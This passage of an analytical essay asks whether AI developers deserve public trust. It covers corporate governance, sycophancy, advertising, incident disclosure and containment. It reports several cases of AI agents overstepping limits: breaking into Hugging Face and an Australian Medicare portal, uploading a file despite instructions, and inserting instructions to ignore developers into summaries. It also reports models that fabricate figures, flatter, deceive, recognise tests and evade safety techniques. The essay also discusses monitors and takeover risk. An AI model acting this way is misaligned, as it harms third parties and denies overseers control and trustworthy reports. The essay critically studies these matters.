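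Hardin's mechanism could not produce this result because it depends on a relationship that both sides want to continue, and the developer and the applicant have no relationship. Affected people also want different things. The bank's savers, for example, would like it to refuse risky borrowers. The standard therefore can't require a developer to give everyone what they want. It could instead require the developer to find out how its software treats applicants and to correct errors like the one above, even if the bank would not pay for the corrections.

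### The comparison with medicine

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many resembling the classic principles of medical ethics, such as respecting autonomy and avoiding harm. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) doubted that such principles would guide developers as they guide doctors. He argued that, compared with medicine, AI development lacked common aims and fiduciary duties, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability.

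Doctors have had centuries to work out what makes a good doctor. The American Medical Association published its first code of ethics in 1847. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and the Tuskegee study led to new American research rules in the 1970s. Software engineers had codes of ethics too, but Mittelstadt found them short and theoretical. AI developers come from many disciplines and work in large teams. Unlike surgeons, who see what happens to their patients, they may never learn how their choices affected people. For example, a programmer who chose the data for loan software will not hear about an applicant the bank turned down.

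Developers have since written much more detailed codes, although some of the best known cover their models rather than their employees. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a "Model Spec" that describes how its models should behave. The public can learn from such a document what to expect of a model, but the document does not give an engineer a professional duty to refuse an improper instruction from her manager.

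Principles are also hard to apply. Suppose 80% of applicants in one group would repay a loan and 60% in another. Software that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. Some people would call this fair because it treats equally reliable borrowers alike, others unfair because the approval rates differ. Two developers could both promise fairness and build different systems. Medicine has ethics committees, licensing boards and a long record of precedents for settling disagreements about how to apply its principles. Mittelstadt noted that researchers had invented methods for building values into technology, but had tried them mostly in universities, where there was no pressure to sell a product quickly.

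More methods exist now. In 2021 the engineers' association IEEE published a standard procedure for dealing with ethical concerns during design. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties decisions about a model to tests of its capabilities, such as hacking. But the campaign coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that the framework specified no safeguards for models at the highest level of risk. When OpenAI's Astra model approached that level in the summer of 2026, the company had to devise those safeguards under pressure.

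Mittelstadt's last concern was accountability. Doctors answer to courts and licensing boards, but programmers usually need no licence that could be revoked, and a professional association can do little more than expel them. Mittelstadt cites a review of many studies which found that codes of ethics made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

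California's SB 53 provides some enforcement by penalizing OpenAI if it breaks its own published safety framework. But the law also gives OpenAI a reason to promise less. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with the law is weaker than the Preparedness Framework. For instance, it largely leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it lacks the commitment to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level of capability.

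### Company structures meant to protect the public

Doctors and patients broadly share a goal, the patient's health, and professional codes require doctors to pursue it. Mittelstadt saw no equivalent of the patient in AI development. Managers press developers to put the company first, and the company's main fiduciary duty is to its shareholders. He grants that hospitals also face commercial pressure, but thinks strict regulation stops it from overriding patients' welfare. The figures on caesareans suggest that he somewhat overestimates this protection. Still, an obstetrician who recommends an unnecessary operation breaches a duty to the patient, while a developer who leaves an error in an applicant's score may breach no duty to the applicant.

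OpenAI and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations, companies that must weigh the public good alongside profit. Anthropic set out its duties in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

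If a bank used Anthropic's models to score a loan applicant, this balance would in principle include her interests. But she could not enforce it, because Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance. Anthropic concedes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form does not make directors directly accountable to other stakeholders.

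A public benefit corporation allows its directors to turn down money. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the company. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have considered the public as well. But being allowed to put the public first doesn't give directors a reason to do so.

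Anthropic tried to give people a reason for confidence in the company by creating a trust whose members have no financial stake in it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. They also helped choose the first trustees. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

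OpenAI began as a nonprofit. It first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of its business, but according to the Delaware Department of Justice (2025), it changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the company. It appoints all the directors, and one of its committees can halt the release of a model. When the directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not the stockholders' financial interests.

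That condition comes closer to a fiduciary duty to the public than anything Mittelstadt found in 2019. There is also some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally asked OpenAI to delay two models and had met no resistance. But nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critique by campaigners. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members had dedicated staff to help them oversee the company.

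OpenAI has not publicly defined what counts as a safety or security decision. Releasing a model that could attack hospitals' computers must count. Selling a model that scores loan applicants unfairly may not, in which case the directors could weigh the applicants' interests against profit. Their duty would then be strictest for disasters that could also ruin OpenAI, and weaker for harms that fall only on other people.

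A board's formal powers may also fail in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Employees revolted and investors pressured the board. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. A later review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about AI safety, but a board that dismissed him over safety would have had to contend with the same employees and investors.

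Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, which belongs to a conventional company, and argues that all three ultimately resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest. AI is so expensive to develop that they have to keep attracting investors. The two delayed models are evidence against such a broad conclusion, as is OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training and testing as Astra became more dangerous. But Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told ABC News that the real test comes when benefiting the public is costly, and outsiders don't know how much money the delays cost.

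### Flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model not only flattered users but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

During one stage of training, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

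A company could end up with a flattering model even if nobody there wants one. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of *a* and quality a weight of 1 − *a*, the candid answer's total is 0.8 − 0.3*a* and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.3*a*. The flattering answer has the higher total once *a* exceeds one-third.

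The update also did well in a trial with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users liked it. The Model Spec already discouraged such behaviour, but none of the tests before release specifically measured it. This is a clear example of Mittelstadt's complaint about principles without methods.

OpenAI gave its users what their ratings indicated they liked, so it was not putting someone else's interests ahead of theirs here. But users, like Hardin's students, can reward only what they can judge. A man who asks whether to sell his house and open a restaurant can tell immediately whether the reply is encouraging, though he may need two years to find out whether the advice was good.

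### Advertising

In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, which made advertisers its customers alongside the users in the same conversation. Adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see the ads, while subscribers to more expensive plans do not. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company selects each ad based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats, and how the user reacted to earlier ads. OpenAI promises that ads are labelled and never influence answers, that advertisers cannot see anyone's chats, and that ads do not appear near sensitive topics such as health. People on the free plan can turn the ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

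OpenAI's ad business grew quickly, and by the end of August it was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). In October, OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform and that over 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week. The August rate comes to less than a dollar a year for each weekly user, so OpenAI would lose very little ad revenue if one person on the free plan left.

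Suppose someone asks how to keep a draughty room warm. The best advice may be to close the curtains and lay a towel along the bottom of the door, but a long discussion of electric heaters would give OpenAI more chances to show ads. Even if nobody ever adjusts an answer to suit an advertiser, advertising could influence answers through the way OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI looks at usage patterns as well as ratings in its trials, so a change that keeps people chatting may look like an improvement, and longer chats now also bring in more money from ads. As with the doctors who accept lunch from drug companies, the influence could go unnoticed.

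The labelled ads pass Baier's test because people can know that advertisers are paying for the service and keep using it, but secret influence on the answers would fail. Outside researchers could look for this influence by asking the same questions from accounts with and without ads, although they would miss any change to a model that both kinds of account share.

A newer ad format makes the conflict more obvious. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that it was testing "Sponsored Agents", which people can talk to after clicking on an ad. Someone who has just asked ChatGPT for impartial advice about heaters could then discuss them with an agent sponsored by a heater company. She has some warning because she chose to click on the ad, but she might easily trust the agent as she trusted ChatGPT a minute earlier.

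### When reliability pays

Commercial interest can also protect users. OpenAI finished releasing the flattering update on a Friday. By Sunday its staff could see from early use, including users' feedback, that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The company later committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when users' ratings were good. These steps left users better off, but a company might have taken them either because it feared losing subscribers or because it worried about harming them, so they are little evidence of OpenAI's motives.

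Businesses that buy AI are often better able to check whether it works for them. A bank that loses $5,000 on every default wants accurate scores, and it can compare them with whether its borrowers repay. A software company soon finds out if AI-written code does not run. A developer that wants these customers has to make its system reliable in the ways they measure. But the bank cannot check the scores of applicants it turned down, because it never lent to them.

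OpenAI easily detected the flattery after the release because it was so blatant. A milder version that made people slightly more likely to return the next day might have lasted much longer. OpenAI also tracks how much people trust ChatGPT, and in March 2026 it said that ads had not affected this trust. That is reassuring about how people react to seeing ads, but their trust would also stay the same if the ads influenced the answers and nobody could tell.

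### Would developers share in a catastrophe?

A pilot shares the passengers' fate, but AI developers do not suffer most of the harm that their systems do to individuals. The people who build a biased credit score, for example, can get a mortgage as easily as before. Developers would share the harm in an extreme catastrophe. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could escape human control and kill most or all of humanity, including the people who built it.

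The founders and engineers of AI companies have families and expect to live in the future they are building, so no sane developer wants to destroy the world. This is a strong reason to doubt that AI companies would knowingly do so for profit. Like a pilot's wish to live, it is also a good reason to expect them to avoid gross recklessness.

But two people who would die in the same disaster may still disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose a developer's founder values his expected gain from success at a tenth of his own life. By Coleman's rule, he should go ahead if success is more than ten times as likely as disaster, so he would accept a risk of up to about 9%. Someone with no stake in the company might value her expected gain at a hundredth of her life, so she would accept a risk of only about 1%. If the true risk were 5%, he would go ahead and she would want him to stop.

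The founder would not always accept more risk than other people. A woman dying of a disease that AI might cure could rationally accept more than the founder would. Many of the benefits of AI already go to people who pay nothing for it, even if most of the profits do not. According to ABC News, Anthropic's founders have committed to giving away 80% of their wealth, which reduces what they stand to gain personally. They would still gain fame and influence, which people may risk a great deal to get.

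The founder may also be wrong about the risk, as Stockton Rush was about the *Titan*. Kreps worries about echo chambers in Silicon Valley, where people really believe that what they are doing is good for humanity. Developers know far more about their systems than the pilots of the 737 MAX knew about MCAS, but they still often cannot predict what a new model will do.

Competition can lead people who fear a disaster to help cause one. Suppose two companies each believe that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if their rival builds a very powerful system first, and 4% if they do it themselves. Each can sincerely say that trying to win makes the world safer, although both would be safer still if neither went ahead. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company would accept most of the measures for slowing AI development only if the whole industry adopted them, and that it expects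 to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. One possible remedy is the promise in OpenAI's founding charter to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building human-level AI first. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by this promise.

Passengers also know they are boarding a plane, and some could take the train instead. Nobody asked most of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe whether they accepted the risk, and they could not avoid it by refusing to use AI.

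## Whether reputation restrains AI developers, and what they can vouch for

A developer with no commercial reason to care about a loan applicant might still treat her well to protect its reputation. In the repeated trust game, reputation restrained a trustee only if someone was likely to detect an abuse, he would lose enough business as a result, and he cared enough about future business for that loss to deter him. How well AI companies meet these conditions depends largely on who is harmed.

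### Harm that nobody notices

Everyone hears about a plane crash, but much of the harm from AI would show up only in statistics. Suppose a chatbot is slightly too reassuring about headaches, so the share of its users who suffer a serious complication within a year rises from 1% to 1.1%. If 10 million people follow its advice, it harms 10,000 of them, and none of them can tell whether they would have fallen ill anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow roughly 160,000 users and an equal number of similar people who never used it. The developer has records of who asked what, so it could run this study more easily than anyone else, but it has little reason to pay for it.

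A developer can fail to notice even a break-in by its own AI agent. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI then searched its records for similar cases and found that another agent had broken into an Australian government website a month earlier. That agent had been researching medical spending and, after failing to get non-public data from one agency, hacked a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

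Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. On 10 September the company emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Agency staff read the email a day later and confirmed the following week that the portal was vulnerable. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

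Services Australia therefore did not know for almost 12 weeks that an AI agent had broken into its portal, and it found out only because OpenAI told it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI replied that it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny blog, 2026, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*). Its wish to be thorough is understandable, but an agency with a security flaw in its website needs early warning more than it needs a full account.

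OpenAI sent the email on 9 September, California time. That day it also published an essay by its chief global affairs officer, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The essay called for a law requiring developers to promptly notify organisations whose systems their models had broken into. OpenAI had by then known about the Medicare breach for at least four weeks.

Where outsiders cannot detect harm, reputation depends on companies reporting on themselves. Suppose a developer would lose three times as much business if someone else exposed an incident as it would if it disclosed the incident itself. The developer then does better by staying silent if the chance of exposure is below one-third. If it expects to be punished for any problem it finds, it also has a reason not to look. An AI company's customers and critics have not promised it the leniency that American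 aviation regulators show to pilots who report their mistakes.

### Customers who leave and people who cannot

An Australian whose medical history is in a government database did not choose OpenAI and cannot take her business elsewhere. Like the loan applicant, she could only hope that OpenAI's customers would leave on her behalf.

Switching to another developer can be hard for customers. A small travel agency that has built its booking service around one company's models would have to rewrite its instructions, retrain its staff and test everything again. If that costs $20,000 and the agency expects to lose $5,000 by staying, it will stay, and the developer will lose nothing. Someone who has talked to the same chatbot every evening for a year may feel that switching would mean starting again with a stranger.

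Customers do switch when they dislike a product. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to unpopular models, problems with how one of them retained users' data, and an impressive rival from OpenAI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same quarter, yet Anthropic still struggled relative to OpenAI. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had its own incidents. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times. Still, there is little sign that customers chose between the two companies by their safety records.

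A developer can also lose customers because of its scruples. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. A refusal that reassures someone worried about surveillance may make a defence official think the company is unreliable. A company may care most about the opinion of whoever pays it most, so wanting a good reputation does not always encourage restraint.

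### When a company has no future to protect

Investors once valued Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, at more than $1 billion. The company faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, and in October 2026 it announced it was bankrupt, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Customers cannot punish a failed company by depriving it of future profits, and families who win damages may have to share what is left with its other creditors.

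The bankruptcy also affected people who had confided in the chatbots. While Character.AI hoped to grow, it had a commercial reason to keep their conversations private. Once it failed, its creditors wanted the best price for its assets, and those conversations might be worth something to a buyer. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. Character.AI said when it announced the auction that user data would pass to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The buyer presumably wants users to stay, so it has a reason to be discreet, but they confided in a different company.

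Even the owners of a healthy company can have too little to lose, because they cannot lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 billion could add $200 million to its value by releasing a model early, at a 10% risk of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, but the owners would lose at most the company, by then worth $1.2 billion. Their expected loss is therefore $120 million, which is less than the $200 million gain, so they release the model. An insurer could pay for the damage and might insist on precautions, but Nolan reports that Anthropic has told investors the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

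Competition can also make a company impatient. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone may lose ground to its rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). If a company's directors believe the next two years will decide who leads the industry, they have less reason to care what people will think of the company in ten years.

However, the largest developers have far more to lose than Character.AI did. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, and much of its value to shareholders comes from profits it has yet to earn. Like the premium in Klein and Leffler's theory, those profits give it a reason to keep its customers' trust. Impatience is probably a smaller problem at a leading developer than at a struggling one, at least while the leader doesn't expect to be overtaken soon.

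### Models that developers held back

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. Public evidence partly supports this reason, though a sceptic might suspect advertising, since calling a product too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, reviewed the evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that the model was much better in practice at finding flaws. The restriction delayed general sales by about two months, until June, when Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale with safeguards that passed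 some requests to a weaker model.

OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

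In August the company had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It paused training and testing of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

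OpenAI has also been unusually open about its agents' misbehaviour. By mid-October it had published 19 cases, according to Fortune. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six of them. One model searched public code for leaked access keys and made up earnings figures when it could not get the real ones. In other cases, agents used a store of internal software as a message board, or uploaded a workbook to the public internet despite instructions to use only local files.

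OpenAI has promised to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer, so outsiders such as Services Australia still have no fixed deadline. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating.

### Reputation, conscience or fear of regulation

Concern for reputation could explain why both companies withheld a model. Criminals using Mythos would probably have attacked some of the businesses that buy Anthropic's products, and the attacks would have made headlines. An agent that deceives people and strays from its task annoys the customers who pay for it. Both companies could also expect some credit for announcing that they had withheld the models.

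Fear of regulation fits some of the other evidence. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices matched new requirements in California and the European Union. The company introduced its new disclosure policy after the Hugging Face break-in, and by then politicians had begun to take a close interest. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped its disclosures would help shape common standards and regulations.

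But a company that only feared regulation would hardly ask for more of it. Lehane wants Congress to impose binding safety requirements on the leading developers, and endorsed four Californian bills, including some that OpenAI had not supported before. Self-interest could still play a part, because a company may want rules that also bind its rivals, or prefer mild rules to harsh ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, criticised a leaked Anthropic draft bill, arguing that it would have overridden much state law and was not clearly better than no bill.

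Conscience is the most plausible motive when a company accepts a loss it could have quietly avoided. In one case OpenAI published, an unreleased model had inserted instructions into summaries of its own work, including instructions to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Outsiders would probably never have learned about them, so a company that cared only about its image would have had good reason to say nothing. Anthropic lost government business over its refusal on surveillance and weapons, and it went to court instead of giving in. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with sometimes making substantial sacrifices to do the right thing, though he considers its safety culture inadequate.

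Self-interest could also explain even these cases. Anthropic may have gained customers and engineers who admired its stand. Some OpenAI employees talk to journalists, which makes exposure more likely and owning up safer. If exposure is more likely than not, even a developer with no conscience should publish, given the losses of 10 and 30 in the earlier example.

The companies' motives are probably mixed, as most doctors' are. Reputation is enough to explain why they withheld particular models, while conscience seems to have contributed to Anthropic's refusal and perhaps to OpenAI's disclosures. The public has the least evidence about cases where restraint would be expensive and invisible. Outsiders would not know whether a company had quietly cancelled a profitable but dangerous project or gone ahead with it, so they could not give it credit or object.

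### A plane's limits and a model's

A pilot can vouch for his plane as well as his intentions. Before an airliner enters service, test pilots fly it in difficult conditions, and the manufacturer publishes its limits, such as maximum speed and weight. Within those limits, the pilot knows how the plane will normally respond, and he can refuse to take off if the wind across the runway is too strong. The 737 MAX showed how dangerous it can be when a manufacturer withholds some of this knowledge from pilots, but even then Boeing itself had the knowledge.

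AI developers often lack such knowledge themselves. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, used to aim for a full understanding of a neural network by breaking it into parts that people could interpret and describing how those parts produced its behaviour. A complete account has proved difficult. As of December 2026, the team concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

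Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them. But Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The newest models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers can see less of it.

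A developer that doesn't understand a model well enough to predict its behavior might still be able to vouch for the barriers that contain it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a similar approach to models in training. The company trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). Staff can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

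These improvements are substantial, and they address many security experts' criticism that basic precautions would have prevented many of the earlier incidents. Chen accepted part of this criticism but told Fried and Sabin that the models' abilities had also grown faster than OpenAI expected. Effective containment is harder to design when a model's abilities can increase sharply from one year to the next. The containment also applies only during training. An agent that books holidays has to use the internet, so its developer must rely more on how the agent behaves and less on limiting what it can access.

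Some faults may be too rare for tests to reveal. If an agent does something dangerous once in 20 million tasks, testers would need about 60 million trials for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. If customers gave the agent 100 million tasks a day, the fault would occur about five times a day. Aircraft manufacturers get around this problem by estimating a plane's risk from the failure rates of its parts. Nobody can yet do this for a neural network, because researchers don't know all the parts that matter or how they would fail.

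OpenAI wants developers to write safety cases, as other dangerous industries do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because every increase in a model's abilities brings new complexity.

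Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how much a developer can currently vouch for. In it, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe tendency to act against its intentions in most situations without its knowledge. Its evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers trained models in adversarial ways, and tests of the models themselves. Some of this evidence alone makes such a tendency only "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining several kinds of evidence.

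Combining checks adds less confidence when they could all fail for the same reason. If three checks would each miss a dangerous model one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. But if the model can recognise a test and behaves well whenever it does, it might pass all three, and the chance of missing it could be as high as one in ten. Anthropic admits that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. It has argued its case carefully, but nobody could convert that case into a failure rate like the one in a billion flight hours that regulators expect of an airliner.

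Developers can still vouch for a good deal, such as how often a particular version of a model answers medical questions correctly, or how well it writes code that customers can test. Doctors prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works, and a developer likewise needs no complete theory of a model to say that it translates French well. Confidence is hardest to justify when an agent has a lot of freedom, faces situations that the tests did not cover, and could cause severe harm.

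### What insiders report

Outsiders cannot examine an unreleased model, so they depend partly on what employees tell them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. In some internal tests, researchers had found these models difficult or impossible to control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

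The two dozen sources know things that the public does not, and they took some risk by talking. But worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so readers cannot tell from these accounts how common the doubts are. Because the sources are anonymous, readers also cannot ask which models they have worked on or judge whether they exaggerate.

People who resign publicly give up more than anonymous sources do, and outsiders can question them. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), which covered the resignation, also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. Coxon and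 Hubinger seem to agree that the danger is serious but disagree about whether Anthropic is dealing with it responsibly.

*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) recounts the departure of David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. Robinson called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. The public relies on these reports to judge OpenAI's models, and few people can have known better than Robinson how the company prepared them, though a departing employee may have private grievances. His resignation resembles the OceanGate engineer's refusal to board the *Titan*, except that the public learned of the resignation in time to take it into account.

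The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio went further in October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). If many took this advice, their departure would be a powerful warning, but the companies would also lose the people most likely to object to a dangerous decision or report an incident that their managers would prefer to ignore.

In their replies to Mills, the companies did not dispute the employees' worries about the models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company might hold back even when it was costly. Anthropic had already delayed training one recent model to improve security. These replies are some evidence of good intentions, but they do not show that either company can control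 its strongest models.

Anthropic's own warnings support the doubters on this point. Nolan reports that the company told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure the models' alignment "may decline as a result". Companies about to sell shares have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk, so the warning is not a forecast, but it is unusually specific and consistent with what Anthropic's researchers have published.

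The company gave this detailed warning to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote little in the filing about the risks to everybody else, and thinks the public needs its own prospectus. Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk from them when it sells them shares. People who never bought shares have no comparable right to hear about the same risk, even if it might harm them.

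### Good intentions without control

Even if a developer's managers and engineers all want its agents to be safe, a hospital that uses one still needs to know whether they can make it safe. Suppose the hospital is 99% sure of the developer's motives and thinks a well-meaning developer would have an 80% chance of being able to control the agent. The chance of good treatment is then about 79%. If the hospital could lose nine times as much as it could gain, Coleman's rule requires that chance to be above 90%. Complete certainty about the developer's motives would raise it only to 80%.

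Baier's patient had the same problem when she fell backwards into the arms of someone kind but weak. Even if the developer has good motives, the hospital's trust is well-grounded only where the developer is also competent. The hospital might be right to trust the developer to report test results honestly, but not to keep an agent under control in situations nobody has tested. If the agent caused no harm in those situations, the hospital would have been partly lucky.

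Good motives help a developer that knows the limits of its competence, because it can decline to go beyond them. A doctor who cannot treat a rare disease can refer the patient to a specialist, and OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because it had found in testing what was wrong with the model. But a developer can only hold back because of dangers it has noticed. OpenAI's staff would presumably have stopped the agent that broke into the Medicare portal if they had known what it was doing, but they didn't find out until about eight weeks later.

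## Laws, audits and duties that could make trust reasonable

If a developer can fail to notice what its own agents are doing, someone outside the company may need to check. Passengers rarely wonder about a pilot's motives, partly because examiners and regulators have already tested the pilot and the plane. Similar checks on AI developers might give a loan applicant good reason to accept a decision made by software from a company she has never heard of. She might then trust the developer, or she might only be relying on it more safely.

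### Trust in people and trust in systems

In *AI and Trust*, a 2023 talk at Harvard, Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust. Interpersonal trust is confidence in a friend's intentions, based on morals and reputation. Social trust is confidence that strangers will behave predictably, and it rests on laws and security technology. Someone who needs a package taken across town can rely on the first kind by asking a friend, or on the second by paying the post office. Social trust also lets a passenger ride with an Uber driver she knows nothing about, because the company tracks the journey and the driver and passenger rate each other afterwards. Only social trust can support a worldwide delivery service, since interpersonal trust is limited to people we know.

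Social trust in this sense is close to what Baier called reliance. The division is less tidy than Schneier suggests, since Uber's ratings are a form of reputation and work among millions of strangers. But it explains the mistake he worries about, treating a service as a friend. People already do this with brands, and they are more likely to do it with a chatbot because it talks like a person and may have data on its user's moods. When a chatbot recommends a hotel, the user cannot tell whether the hotel suits her or has paid the developer. Schneier calls such systems "double agents" and thinks companies make them seem human because they profit from the confusion.

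He wants governments to regulate the companies that control AI and require them to be transparent. He also wants universities, non-profit groups or governments to build public models that would be accountable to voters instead of customers. These measures could make a chatbot a dependable service, though not a friend, and the loan applicant never wanted friendship from the software.

### Evidence that people can use

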